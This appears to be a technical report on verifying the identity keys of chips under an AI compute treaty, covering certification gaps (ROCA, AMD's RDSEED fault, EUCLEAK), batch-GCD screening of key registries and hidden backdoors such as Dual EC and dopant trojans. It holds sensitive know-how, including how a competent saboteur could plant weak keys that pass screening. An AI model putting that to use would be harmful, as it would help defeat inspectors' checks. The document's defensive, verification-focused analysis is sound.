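Ingo Schubert, who worked for the security company RSA, defended the evaluators ten days after the flaw became public. In *ROCA: Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), he argues that a certificate shows only that the manufacturer implemented a stated function securely, not that the function is a good idea. The evaluation covers whatever the target of evaluation names. Schubert found that the certificate of a similar Infineon chip included the random number generator but did not mention a check on primes. He concludes that the security of Fast Prime was never part of the evaluation.

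Schubert adds that shortcuts are common in RSA, that slow key generation makes users pull their cards out of the reader, and that most designers would have made Infineon's choice. The last claim is doubtful, since Joye and Paillier had published a fast method without the flaw in 2006. His reading of the certificate fits the 2015 table better than Infineon's statement does. Schubert and Infineon disagree on whether the evaluation covered Fast Prime, but neither claims that the evaluators measured how unpredictable its primes were.

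For a treaty, the defence is a reason to rely less on existing certificates. BSI's report describes the M7892 as suitable for applications with the highest security requirements and for any that need a "secure root of trust". A government that read this and saw the EAL 6 rating could reasonably believe that the chip made strong keys.

The parties could fix this by writing the claims themselves. Common Criteria allows a group of users to write a protection profile, a template of requirements for a type of product. The M7892 followed a general 2007 profile for security chips, and Infineon added the cryptographic libraries as extra functions of its own. A treaty profile could make key generation mandatory, require a published method and set a minimum key strength. The laboratory would then have to test those points before passing the chip.

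### What happened to the certificate after the flaw

BSI's rules require a certificate holder to report vulnerabilities to it immediately.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | BSI first certifies the M7892 with RSA library v1.02.013 |
| November 2015 | BSI renews the certificate, reusing some earlier results |
| February 2017 | Nemec and colleagues tell Infineon about the flaw |
| September 2017 | BSI renews the certificate with the same RSA library |
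| October 2017 | Nemec and colleagues disclose the flaw publicly |
| January 2018 | BSI renews it again, with v2.07.003 as an alternative library |
| November 2020 | BSI renews it with both versions |
| 2024 | BSI renews it with three versions, including v1.02.013 |

The most troubling entry is the September 2017 renewal, which BSI (2017) issued seven months after Infineon learned of the flaw and six weeks before the public did. BSI's report mentions no problem with RSA keys. It says the work focused on a new library for symmetric encryption and on "adjustments regarding crypto security functionality", which it does not explain. Infineon had also replaced the RSA library's 2011 user guide with a new edition dated June 2017. The new guide may have warned developers about Fast Prime, but BSI's report would not have alerted anyone else.

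The certificate renewed in January 2018 was more useful. It added a row for RSA key generation, which BSI rated above 100 bits for keys of 1,976 to 4,096 bits, but only in the new library. BSI also said that it could give no statement on the strength of CryptoGeneratePrimeMask(), a function that developers might use when generating keys. A reviewer who found that function in a chip's firmware would know to ask about it.

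But BSI did not name the flaw in its results or its notes for users, and the old library stayed on the certificate. The title of the latest certificate, BSI (2024), still lists it as an option. BSI may have good reason for this, because the old library can sign safely with a key made elsewhere, and cards already in use depend on it. However, two chips with the same certificate number could contain different libraries. A customer can identify the library version by comparing a hash of the library file with a list in the security target, but a treaty inspector holding a finished chip would need the manufacturer's help.

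The flaw also reached products with other certificates. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, a page in a public database of certified products, lists at least ten later certificates that refer to the M7892's 2012 certificate, including French and South Korean ones. One is the chip's own renewal, and some of the others may cover products that never used the RSA library, so the reviewer would have to ask each manufacturer to check. A certificate's expiry date does not show whether a product is affected either. According to sec-certs, the 2012 certificate moved to the archive only in September 2019, nearly two years after the flaw was disclosed.

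### What NIST's certificate for AMD covers

NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E183* (2024) covers a noise source named "AMD TRNG Entropy Source for RDSEED" in the Zen 5 server processors code-named Turin and in several related designs. The laboratory, atsec, credited each 32-bit output with 29 bits of entropy, and NIST issued the certificate on 3 September 2024.

A program on a faulty Zen 5 chip could receive far less entropy than the certified 29 bits per 32-bit number. Under Price's heavy load, more than one successful read in ten returned zero, so each number had at most 3.3 bits of min-entropy. If a program joined eight such numbers to make a 256-bit seed, and zeros occurred independently, the seed would have about 27 bits of min-entropy instead of 232.

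The 29-bit figure is for the noise source's output, while Price measured what reached a program, so the comparison does not show that atsec made a mistake. Most of a laboratory's evidence comes from raw samples, taken well before the data reaches the logic that misreported failures.

The certificate's list of test environments also suggests that the noise source may be outside the processor cores. It includes "EPYC EIOD2.0" and "Ryzen RIOD2.0", which probably refer to I/O dies, the separate pieces of silicon that connect a processor's cores to memory and other devices. If the noise source is there, a core running RDSEED has to request a number from the I/O die and wait for the answer. A fault in that exchange would appear when many cores made requests at once, as it did in Price's test. AMD has not confirmed this explanation.

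AMD's public document for an older product's certificate shows how easily a reader could misunderstand the scope. The noise comes from ring oscillators, loops of circuitry that switch back and forth with slightly irregular timing (AMD, 2024). Software can read the raw output or use RDSEED, which includes the conditioning. A buyer could take this to mean that the laboratory tested RDSEED in all its forms. AMD's table lists the tested processor for each product line, such as a single Ryzen Embedded V2546 for the V2000 series.

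Certificate E183 does not give the processors' workload during sampling or the widths of RDSEED that atsec used, if it used the instruction at all. A reviewer should ask AMD for both. NIST has marked the certificate as open for reuse. Its validation history has only one entry, from September 2024, and does not mention the fault that became public a year later.

The server maker Thomas-Krenn points out in *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-7055* that the first public report of the fault bypassed AMD's confidential reporting procedure. NIST, the laboratory and any hostile user could therefore have learned of it as soon as AMD did.

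For attestation, a different AMD certificate may matter more. AMD's processors contain a small security processor, which handles the keys that sign attestation reports. AMD (2025) describes the cryptographic module of Turin's security processor for FIPS 140-3, the successor to FIPS 140-2. atsec also prepared this document and last updated it on 8 October 2025, about a week before Price's report. The RDSEED fault affects the module only if its firmware gets random numbers through the faulty forms of the instruction. A reviewer should find out where the firmware gets them before using E183 to draw any conclusion about the keys.

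### Flaws in the certified parts themselves

In the Infineon and AMD cases, the flaw probably lay outside what the evaluators measured. In two other cases, the flaw arose inside the certified functions.

Yubico, which makes small security keys for logging in to computers, issued an advisory in June 2019 about its YubiKey FIPS Series. FIPS 140-2 requires a device to test itself when it powers up. In firmware versions 4.4.2 and 4.4.4, those tests left predictable data in the buffer that supplied the device's first random numbers. Up to 80 of the 256 bits in an ECDSA nonce could be fixed, so an attacker with several signatures might have computed the private key. Yubico's ordinary keys did not have the fault. (Predictable patterns in random numbers had earlier exposed RSA keys on Taiwanese identity cards.)

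A test of the noise source would have missed Yubico's fault, which occurred later in the process. A test of random numbers drawn in bulk would also have missed it, because only the first few numbers after power-up were bad. To find it, a reviewer would have had to restart the device many times and compare the first numbers from each restart. SP 800-90B includes a restart test, but it covers only the noise source.

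The second case also involves Infineon. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon's ECDSA code. The time the code took to divide by the secret nonce k varied slightly with the value of k. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a nearby probe and recovered the private key of a YubiKey 5 from them. He reported that the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

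EUCLEAK is evidence that the evaluators did not just look in the wrong place. They searched for the type of leak it describes and still missed this one. BSI's 2015 report lists protections against power analysis for Infineon's elliptic-curve library. The attack needs physical access and specialist equipment, which protects most YubiKey owners, but a treaty host would have the chip in its own building for years.

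EUCLEAK also limits the value of elliptic-curve keys as a replacement for RSA. Deriving the nonce from the key and the message protects against a bad random number generator, but not against EUCLEAK, because the chip still has to divide by the nonce and the division leaks the nonce.

### What a study of thousands of certificates found

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria website. Their software extracted details from the accompanying documents and matched product names and versions to the US National Vulnerability Database. It also recorded which certificates refer to each other. The database behind *Comparing certificates* uses these references to trace Infineon's library from product to product.

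Janovsky and colleagues found private-key flaws in products with high assurance levels. Besides ROCA, they name Minerva and TPM-Fail, two attacks from 2019 that recovered ECDSA keys by timing the chip as it signed. They also found that some security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This suggests either that parts of the certification process improve products or that more careful companies choose the stricter requirements.

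The results need care because about one match in ten was wrong in the samples that the researchers checked by hand. More importantly, the database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported. A chip that few outsiders can buy or examine will have a clean record whatever its quality. This applies especially to a chip that a treaty host makes for its own use.

Janovsky and colleagues say that certification takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Its main assumption, they say, is that a sound development process will probably lead to a secure product. They cite a study showing that the highest certification levels require formal mathematical proof about the specification but not about the code. They also cite researchers who found products with critically flawed random number generators by reading the public FIPS 140 documents by hand. These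 documents can reveal flaws even though they leave out a great deal.

### How the rules have changed

FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list, and it advises government agencies not to rely on historical certificates when buying products for new systems.

Evaluators now give entropy far more attention than they did when Infineon's library first passed. NIST has required evidence for noise sources under SP 800-90B, and SP 800-90C (Barker and colleagues, 2025) covers how to combine a noise source and a DRBG into a complete generator. When laboratories can seek certificates for complete generators, testing will cover more of the path from the noise to the program. In Germany, BSI published a revised edition of AIS 20/31, its technical rules for random number generators, in 2024.

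These changes would make a repeat of the Zen 5 fault somewhat less likely, provided the certified generator includes the logic that delivers numbers to software. They would not have caught Infineon's flaw, because the chip's random numbers were not the problem.

The American signature standard, NIST's FIPS 186-5 (2023), prescribes how a module may generate RSA primes, and RSALib's formula is not one of the permitted methods. The previous edition also listed permitted methods, yet affected devices held FIPS 140-2 certificates. One difficulty is that random key generation has no single right answer for a laboratory to compare with, so a test can confirm that each key is valid and still miss that the method never produces certain keys. A reviewer should therefore check that the key generation function has its own algorithm certificate, and ask what the test involved.

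### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can answer some of these questions from public documents. The manufacturer or the laboratory would have to answer the rest, and a treaty could require them to.

1. Do the chip revision, firmware and library versions in the host's data centre match those on the certificate exactly? If the certificate covers several versions of a library, which one does this chip use?
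2. Does the security target claim key generation as a function, and does the certifying body state how strong the resulting keys are?
3. Which published standard does key generation follow? If the answer is none, who analysed the method, and can the inspector's own cryptographers see it?
4. Did the laboratory read the source code for key generation in this evaluation, or did it reuse an earlier result?
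5. How many keys did the laboratory generate, and did it examine their distribution as well as checking that they worked?
6. Where does the entropy certificate's coverage end? The reviewer needs to know which instructions and output widths the laboratory sampled, and under what load.
7. Are the first random numbers after power-up as good as later ones?
8. Did the laboratory test for leaks of the ECDSA nonce, and did it assume an attacker who could keep the chip for years?
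9. Which functions did the certifying body decline to rate, and does the chip's firmware call any of them?
10. Which other certificates does this one rely on, and has anybody reported a flaw in those products?
11. Who chose the laboratory, who paid it, and does every treaty party recognise its results?
12. If the manufacturer learns of a flaw, how soon must it tell the inspector?

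## Screening the public keys of many chips, and what screening cannot show

Certificates describe a chip's design, but an inspector also needs to know about the keys the factory put into the chips. Under a treaty with a chip registry, the inspector would hold the public key of every registered chip, perhaps a million of them, and could compare them all without opening a chip. Some faults that nobody could see in a single key become obvious when the inspector compares a million. The inspector can look for identical keys, RSA keys that share a prime, signs of known flaws, and keys that do not fit the generator the manufacturer says it used.

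### Identical keys and shared primes

If chips generate their keys properly, the chance that any two of a million 256-bit keys match is about one in 10⁶⁵. A match between two different chips therefore almost certainly means that a generator failed or somebody copied a key. An inspector can find matches by sorting the list of keys.

Two RSA keys can also share just one of their primes. Suppose two chips start from the same poor seed, and each picks up a little fresh noise while making its key. They may draw the same first prime and then different second primes. Their public keys look unrelated, but as Amiet and Romailler (2018) explain in a set of conference slides, anyone who has both can break both. The shared prime is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of the two keys, the largest number that divides both, and Euclid's algorithm finds it without factoring either key. With keys of 187 and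 253, dividing 253 by 187 leaves 66, dividing 187 by 66 leaves 55, and dividing 66 by 55 leaves 11. Since 11 divides 55 exactly, it is the shared prime, and the keys are 11 × 17 and 11 × 23.

A million keys make about 500 billion pairs. Batch GCD avoids checking each pair by comparing every key with all the others at once. With a third key of 247 added to the two above, it works like this:

1. Multiply all the keys together: 187 × 247 × 253 = 11,685,817.
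2. For each key, find the remainder when the product of the other keys is divided by it. For 187 the other two multiply to 62,491, which leaves 33. The remainders for 247 and 253 are 134 and 143.
3. Take the GCD of each key and its remainder. For 187 and 33 it is 11, and for 253 and 143 it is 11 again. For 247 and 134 it is 1, so that key shares nothing.

The computer multiplies the keys in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on up to the full product. It then works back down through these products to get the remainders, which takes far less computation than starting afresh for each key.

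### Taiwan's identity cards

The best-documented screen of keys made inside certified chips is *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, by Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013). Each Taiwanese identity card makes its own RSA keys when an official places it in a registration device, and the government publishes the certificates online. In March 2012 the researchers downloaded about 3 million certificates, of which more than 2 million had 1,024-bit keys.

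Sorting the list turned up 171,366 keys that appeared more than once. All of these seemed harmless, because people who renewed a certificate had kept their old key. An inspector who found matching entries would likewise have to check whether they belong to one chip or two.

Batch GCD then took 45 minutes on four cores of a desktop processor and broke 103 keys. The shared primes had regular patterns. One, found in 46 keys, was the first prime after the binary number written as two ones followed by 510 zeros. Others repeated a short pattern such as 001 along their whole length. From these patterns, Bernstein and colleagues guessed how the failing generator behaved and listed the 164 primes it would produce from patterns of up to seven bits. Dividing every key by each of these primes broke 18 more keys, and longer patterns broke another four.

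Some primes followed a pattern except for a few wrong bits. Coppersmith's method, which researchers later used against Infineon's keys, can find a prime if enough of it is already known, and the pattern supplied the known part. This broke another 59 keys, for a total of 184. The shared-prime test had missed 81 of these because they had no prime in common with any other key.

The cause was a hardware generator that sometimes failed. The chip offered health tests that should have caught failures this severe, but the authority that issued the cards estimated that it had issued about 10,000 with the tests switched off. The chip held a Common Criteria certificate at EAL 4+, and the card held a FIPS 140-2 certificate that applied only to a mode of operation in which the tests ran.

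When Bernstein and colleagues first reported the shared primes, the authorities revoked and replaced only the affected certificates and cards. In 2013, after a longer list of broken keys, the authorities began asking 408 registration offices to trace the rest of the batch. The researchers argue that a repeated prime shows the generator is faulty, as well as the keys that contain it, so every key from that generation of hardware must be withdrawn. That is the right rule for a treaty registry, since 184 broken keys pointed to some 10,000 suspect cards.

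### Marks of known flaws

Once researchers have described a flaw, an inspector can search for it directly. This is simplest when a generator is so poor that every key it could make can be listed. From 2006 to 2008, an error in Debian, a version of Linux, left the cryptographic library OpenSSL with almost no randomness. Its keys depended only on the type of computer and the number the system had assigned to the running program. Heninger (2017) counts 294,912 possible keys for each key length, and anyone can check a registry against a list of them.

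Flawed keys can stay in use for a long time. In *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*, Lenski (2025), of the security company SandboxAQ, compared about 20 million keys with the Debian lists. He found faulty keys still in use on 12 remote-login servers, on 14 servers for encrypted web and similar traffic, and by five users of code-hosting sites, at least two of them very active.

The same survey ran batch GCD over about 11.5 million RSA keys and found no shared large primes apart from Debian's. This is a great improvement on 2012, when two research groups reported that they had computed the private keys of 0.5% of the internet's secure web servers, mostly because small networked devices had made keys with poor random numbers (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, 2016). Lenski also found nothing wrong with millions of keys from recent Certificate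 Transparency logs, the public lists of web certificates that authorities issue, and credits the logs with making those authorities check keys more carefully. A public register of chip certificates might have the same effect on chipmakers.

A quick test of the remainder identifies the flawed Infineon keys, and Nemec and colleagues ran it wherever they could obtain keys.

| Where they looked | Sample | Flawed |
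|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 (54.87%) |
| Estonian e-residents, foreigners with a digital identity | 4,414 people | All |
| Estonian identities held on mobile phones | 30,471 people | None |
| Laptops with a TPM | 41 models | 10 |
| Login keys of GitHub's developers | 4.7 million keys | 447 |
| Public directory of PGP email keys | 9 million keys | 2,892 |
| Root certificates that web browsers trust | 173 certificates | None |

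The screening found no flawed keys in root certificates, which is reassuring because a forged root would have undermined every certificate below it. Most of the other rows depend on which keys the researchers could get. They could measure Estonia's exposure because it ran a public service for looking up citizens' keys. For three other countries, they had only a few physical documents. They found the flaw in the Slovak documents but could not tell whether it affected every Slovak card or only one series. TPMs had no key directory, so the researchers had to test laptops one by one.

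A searchable list also helps an attacker, who can pick out the weak keys before spending any money on breaking them. Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, put the number of affected cards at almost 750,000 and quoted an official who said that Estonia had restricted access to its key database after learning of the flaw. Treaty parties would also have to decide whether to restrict access to their registry. Restricting it would hinder a host's rivals, but it would not stop the host from attacking its own chips, because the host already has their public keys. It would also shut out the independent researchers who found the Taiwanese and Infineon flaws.

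### Which generator made a key

Even keys without a known flaw can show where they came from. In *The Million-Key Question*, Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016) generated more than 60 million RSA key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 kinds of smartcard, and found that designers' small choices leave traces in the public key.

Many generators set the top two bits of each prime to 1 so that the product always has its full length. Each prime is then at least three quarters of its largest possible value, so the key is at least nine sixteenths of the largest possible value for its length. A key smaller than that must have come from a different kind of generator. Several makes of card use only primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The product of two such primes always leaves a remainder of 1, so a key that leaves 3 did not come from one of those cards.

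None of these traces makes a key easier to break. Švenda and colleagues combined nine bits of such evidence from each key and sorted the 38 sources into 13 distinguishable groups. They identified the right group for 40% of single keys, 85% of batches of ten keys from one source, and 93% of batches of 100. Accuracy varied greatly between groups. It was 60% with one key and 99.4% with ten for Infineon's card, but under 1% with one key for the group containing Microsoft's software.

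The method always misidentifies a generator missing from its reference collection, so it is better at disproving a claim than at identifying an unknown source. That suits an inspector, who would start from the manufacturer's claim that the chips made their own keys. The inspector could make reference keys on sample chips supplied by the manufacturer, who would then have to explain any batch in the registry with a different pattern.

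Parsovs (2020) made such a comparison of Estonia's public certificates in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* and concluded that the card manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip, against the security requirements. In several cases it had put the same private key into different people's cards, which let those people impersonate each other. It had also put corrupted public keys into some certificates, and Parsovs recovered the private key from one of these. The Estonian newspaper Postimees reported that the authorities took nearly 18 months to confirm that keys had been generated outside the chip, and that researchers commissioned to check this counted 74,581 affected cards.

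Generating a key outside the chip is the kind of breach that matters most for a treaty, because a copy of the key may still exist. Even if the generator was excellent and the key impossible to guess, whoever ran the factory's computer could have kept it. The screen worked because the outside program left different traces in the public keys than the chip does. If the manufacturer had used the chip's method on its own computer, screening the public keys would not have detected the breach.

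### Elliptic-curve keys reveal less

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and flaws in how a chip chose those primes can show up in the product, either as a prime shared with another key or as unusual remainders when the product is divided by small primes. An elliptic-curve public key is a point on the curve computed from the private key, and it has no comparable visible features. If a faulty chip always set the first 20 bits of its private keys to zero, the resulting points would still be scattered over the whole curve with no visible pattern.

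The inspector can still make some checks:

- Look for identical keys.
- Confirm that each key is a valid point on the agreed curve.
- Compare the registry with the keys that known faulty seeds would produce.
- Test for very small private keys. Standard methods find a private key below 2⁶⁴ in roughly 2³² steps, which takes a computer minutes or hours.
- Test for private keys that differ by a small number, as they would if a factory used a counter. Subtracting one public key from the other then gives a small multiple of the curve's standard starting point.

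Each of these checks catches a gross failure, but a subtler bias would pass them all. Elliptic-curve keys avoid flaws like Infineon's, but an inspector learns much less from a registry of them than from a registry of RSA keys.

Screening signatures can reveal some flaws that screening public keys cannot. The inspector should screen the archive of signed reports as well as the keys, because repeated or biased ECDSA nonces can give a private key away. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) is a wide survey of TPM chips, and the software published with it recovers a private key from only nine signatures made by certain versions of Intel's firmware TPM, in which some bits of the nonce were fixed. According to Švenda (2025), in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, the flaw received no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue because the product counted as outdated. A host could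 still hold such products for years.

### How many duplicates to expect

An inspector who finds no duplicates will want to know what that proves. The answer depends on the number of chips, N, and on the entropy behind each key, b bits. There are about N²/2 pairs of chips, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ᵇ, so the expected number of matching pairs is

N² / 2ᵇ⁺¹

For a million chips, N² is 10¹². If the real entropy is 32 bits, the inspector should expect 10¹² divided by 2³³, or about 116 matching pairs. At 64 bits the expected number is about 0.00000003, so the inspector would almost certainly see none.

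The table also includes the case in which only 10,000 of the million chips are faulty, about the size of the Taiwanese batch. The last column assumes that the attacker knows how the chip turns a seed into a key, and that one processor can turn 10 million seeds a second into public keys. That rate is a rough guess for a modern graphics processor.

| Real entropy | Matching pairs if all million chips are faulty | Matching pairs if 10,000 are faulty | Time for one processor to try every seed |
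|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2 bits (Debian's flaw) | 1.7 million | 170 | 0.03 seconds |
| 32 bits | 116 | 0.01 | 7 minutes |
| 40 bits | 0.45 | 0.00005 | 31 hours |
| 48 bits | 0.002 | 0.0000002 | 11 months |
| 64 bits | 0.00000003 | 0.000000000003 | 58,000 years |

In the 32-bit row, if the fault affects one chip in a hundred, the inspector has about a 1% chance of seeing any duplicate, although a single processor could break every faulty key in minutes. Screening the whole registry at once is therefore not much use against a bad batch, but it works better when the same fault affects the whole product line.

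The 58,000 years in the last row is the time for one processor. An AI developer may own 100,000, which would take seven months. The host would find its first key much sooner, because it can look up each public key it computes in the full list. With a million targets, the first match should come after about 2⁶⁴ divided by a million tries, which would take one processor three weeks and a thousand processors half an hour. Unlike an ordinary thief, who wants one particular victim's key, the host can see which keys it has broken and then decide which chips to move abroad.

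Doubling the number of keys lets the test detect generators with only two more bits of entropy. Lenski's survey covered about 23 million primes. If they had all come from a generator with 48 bits of entropy, the expected number of matches would be about one. Lenski found none, but that result cannot distinguish a generator with 55 bits of entropy from one with 256.

An inspector with sample chips could make more keys than the registry holds. The inspector would have to restart the chip before each key, because the seed may be the weak part and a DRBG that keeps running will not repeat its output. At one second for each restart and key, 100 chips would take nearly four months to make a billion keys, and the test could then detect weak seeding up to about 59 bits of entropy. Where the reviewer can get raw samples from the noise source, testing those is a far more efficient way to measure entropy.

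The formula also assumes that chips draw their seeds from a common pool. Bernstein and colleagues give the counterexample of a card that puts its own serial number into the top bits of each prime. No two cards would share a prime, but an attacker who knew a card's serial number could predict much of each of its primes. The question page accompanying the study, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (2013), reports no repeated factors among Taiwan's newer 2,048-bit keys but adds, for the same reason, that this "is also not an indication of security".

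### Weaknesses designed to go unnoticed

All the flaws described so far were probably accidents, and accidental flaws tend to leave patterns that tests can detect. Someone who plants a weakness can make the keys pass every test above. Four works published between 1996 and 2016 show how well such a weakness can be hidden.

In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described kleptography, the use of cryptography to steal secrets from cryptographic devices. In their RSA example, the device encrypts a hint about one of its primes with the designer's encryption key and hides the result in its own public key. The designer uses the matching decryption key to read the hint and recover the private key. Anyone else would have to break the encryption to tell this public key from a normal one. An inspector who took the device apart and found the designer's encryption key would know that the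 device's keys were compromised, but could not compute the private keys even with the whole registry of public keys.

Random number generators can carry the same kind of trapdoor. Dual EC, a generator that NIST standardised in 2006, used two fixed points on an elliptic curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that anyone who knew a number linking the two points could predict all later output from a short stretch of it. They did not claim that anyone knew this number. The standard's points came from the US National Security Agency, and in 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. No one has published the linking number, and statistical tests of the output would not have revealed the trapdoor.

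Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC with its own point in its firewalls. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in them. A team led by Stephen Checkoway analysed the firmware and reported in 2016 that somebody had replaced Juniper's point in 2012. Whoever knew the number behind the new point could decrypt customers' private connections. The generator worked as well after the change as before, so a screen for duplicates or bias would have found no difference. Juniper had also meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden the part an attacker needs, but a programming error made the software skip that step.

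The weakness can also lie in the transistors. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues used Intel's published design to work out how a factory could sabotage a random number generator by altering the doping (the trace impurities that give silicon its electrical properties) of a few transistors. The wiring would be unchanged, so comparing the chip's visible layers with the design would reveal nothing. The change would leave as few as 32 bits of each 128-bit number unpredictable, and they chose the fixed values so that the generator would still pass its built-in self-test. The output also passed NIST's standard statistical tests. They showed this by analysis, without manufacturing a sabotaged processor. A year later Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal changed doping, although the examiner has to strip the chip layer by layer.

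If a factory altered every chip using Becker's version with 32 unpredictable bits, screening a registry of a million public keys would reveal about 116 matching pairs. A saboteur who understood this calculation would leave 64 unpredictable bits, or mix in the serial number, and no pairs would match. Screening public keys can therefore detect accidents and careless sabotage. To guard against a competent saboteur, the inspector needs the chip's full method for generating keys, a way to replay it with known random numbers, and physical examination of chips chosen at random. The inspector could also contribute random numbers when a chip makes its key.

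### Telling an accident from a planted flaw

If screening finds weak keys, they have to be replaced whatever the cause. But a government will respond very differently if it thinks its rival cheated than if it thinks a factory made a mistake.

The record suggests that flaws in chips are usually accidental. Švenda's slides list 26 security flaws found in cryptographic chips and cards between 1996 and 2025. Several of them, such as the Taiwanese, Infineon and YubiKey cases, involve the generation of keys or random numbers, and none has been shown to be deliberate. Outsiders found most of the 26, and manufacturers working alone found only three. Švenda thinks outsiders have probably missed many more, because they usually cannot see a chip's design. If honest companies ship this many flaws, finding one in a host's chips is weak evidence of cheating.

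A host also has a reason not to plant a flaw that its rivals could use. Anyone who worked out the pattern in Taiwan's or Infineon's keys could attack them, so a flaw of that kind looks more like carelessness. A flaw that only one party can use needs something like Dual EC's linked points or Young and Yung's hidden encryption key, which do not arise by chance.

The argument has limits. Someone who plants a flaw may accept some risk from rivals if the flaw looks like a common mistake, because that gives them an excuse. No one publicly exploited Infineon's formula for at least five years, which is longer than a host might need. Juniper's product seems to combine sabotage and accident. Someone clearly replaced the point, but the error that exposed the generator's output looks like an ordinary programming mistake, though the published analysis could not establish whether it was one.

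Considering the manufacturer's motive does not settle the matter either, because a manufacturer could have cut corners to save money. In Estonia the manufacturer had broken an explicit rule in tens of thousands of cards, and Postimees quoted an official who called it a procedural mistake. Parsovs, in an account from the University of Tartu, described the breach as the most significant finding of his research and said that certification of the card platforms had been just a formality. An inspector cannot determine from either description whether anyone kept copies of the keys.

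Evidence from outside the keys is more useful for judging whether a flaw was deliberate. Dated design records can show when an odd constant entered the design and what reason the engineers gave. A flaw that also appears in chips the host sells abroad, or uses to protect its own secrets, was probably not aimed at the inspectors. A flaw that appears only in chips covered by the treaty is much more suspicious, as is a chip whose transistors differ from the submitted design. A host that planned ahead could forge some of these records, but it would have to involve more people and keep the story consistent for years.

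An inspector can rarely prove intent from the keys alone, so a treaty that required such proof for penalties would seldom impose any. The parties could instead require the manufacturer to explain every fixed number in its generators before the chips go into service, and to derive each one by a public procedure that leaves no room for choice. An unexplained constant would then be a breach, regardless of who chose it or why.

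## Issuing identity keys without relying on one generator

Screening a key registry can expose a careless factory, but a competent saboteur's keys would pass. A treaty could reduce that risk by changing how factories make keys, so that the keys stay secret even if one generator is bad or one party is dishonest.

### Four ways to give a chip its key

The chip can make the key itself, as Infineon's TPMs do with their attestation keys. If the random number generator and the key-generation program are sound, nobody else ever holds the private key. If either is faulty, no second source compensates for the fault.

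Alternatively, a machine in the factory can make the key and load it into the chip, which engineers call injection. The machine can use a large, well-tested generator and take as long as it needs to find primes, and an inspector can examine one machine more easily than a million chips. But whoever runs the machine or taps its cable could copy the key.

The third method is to burn a random secret into the chip's fuses, tiny links that can be set only once, and let the chip compute its keys from that secret whenever it starts. The usual scheme is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the industry body Trusted Computing Group. The chip hashes the secret together with a fingerprint of its first firmware, uses the result to make a key pair, and passes a derived secret to the next layer of firmware, which does the same. Altered firmware therefore produces different keys. The chip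 needs no random numbers after it leaves the factory, but anyone who knows the fused secret can compute every key derived from it, so a reviewer of a chip that uses DICE still has to find out who made the secret. The DICE standard deliberately leaves many details open, and Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies some of them, including the size of the secret and how it gets into the chip.

The last method reads the secret from the chip's own physical variation, using a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF). When some kinds of memory cell power on, tiny manufacturing differences push each one towards 0 or 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. Nobody writes the secret, so the factory has no list of secrets to lose. However, some cells don't settle on the same value every time, so the chip needs stored correction data, which must not reveal too much of the pattern. The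 entropy depends on how evenly the factory's process spreads the variation, which a reviewer can judge only by measuring many chips. Despite the name, Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues cloned a PUF in 2013 by reading the pattern from one chip and using an ion beam to reproduce it in another.

| Method | Who could know the key | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Made on the chip | Anyone who can predict the chip's generator or exploit its key-making program | No copy need ever exist outside the chip |
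| Injected by the factory | The factory, and anyone with access to its machines | One good generator, which an inspector can examine |
| Derived from a fused secret | Whoever made, loaded or read the secret | The chip needs no random numbers in use |
| Derived from physical variation | Anyone who can read the pattern in a laboratory | No stored secret while the power is off |

### Estonia's test of injection

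Parsovs found duplicated keys and keys made outside the chip on Estonia's identity cards. Both violated the manufacturer Gemalto's contract, which required each chip to make its own keys and never release them. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, Gemalto had set up the police machines that updated cards at service offices to generate the keys and transfer them to the cards. The likely reason was speed, since a card can take minutes to make an RSA key. A police audit found that the agency had not known that Gemalto was doing this. Parsovs told the University of Tartu that security audits had missed the practice for five years. Gemalto denied any violation. Estonia sued it for 152 million euros, and the case was still running in autumn 2020, according to the University of Tartu course notes *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2020).

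The practice was detectable from the public keys. *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (2020), a set of slides from the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University, explains that the first eight bits of a public key made on these chips, read as a number, should lie between 144 and 167. Some of Estonia's keys fell outside that range, so the chips could not have made them.

The duplicates are more worrying than the odd first bytes. They mean that either private keys had stayed on a computer in a police office after being loaded into a card, or the outside generator was also faulty and repeated a key. Arne Ansper, of the company that investigated, did not know whether any inquiry could establish if anyone had copied the keys. About 12,500 of the 74,581 affected cards were still in use when the authorities announced the fault, and their holders had two weeks to replace them.

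Estonia had a contract, audits and a public list of keys, but only the list exposed the breach of contract. The contract could not prevent the breach because the cards accepted keys generated outside them. A treaty could require chips that have no command for loading a complete private key. An inspector can check this on sample chips more easily than they can check a factory's daily practices.

### Keys in current AI and server processors

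By 2026 the main makers of data centre processors had settled on similar signature schemes, mostly ECDSA on the 384-bit curve P-384. They differ in where the secret behind the key comes from and in how much they publish about its origin.

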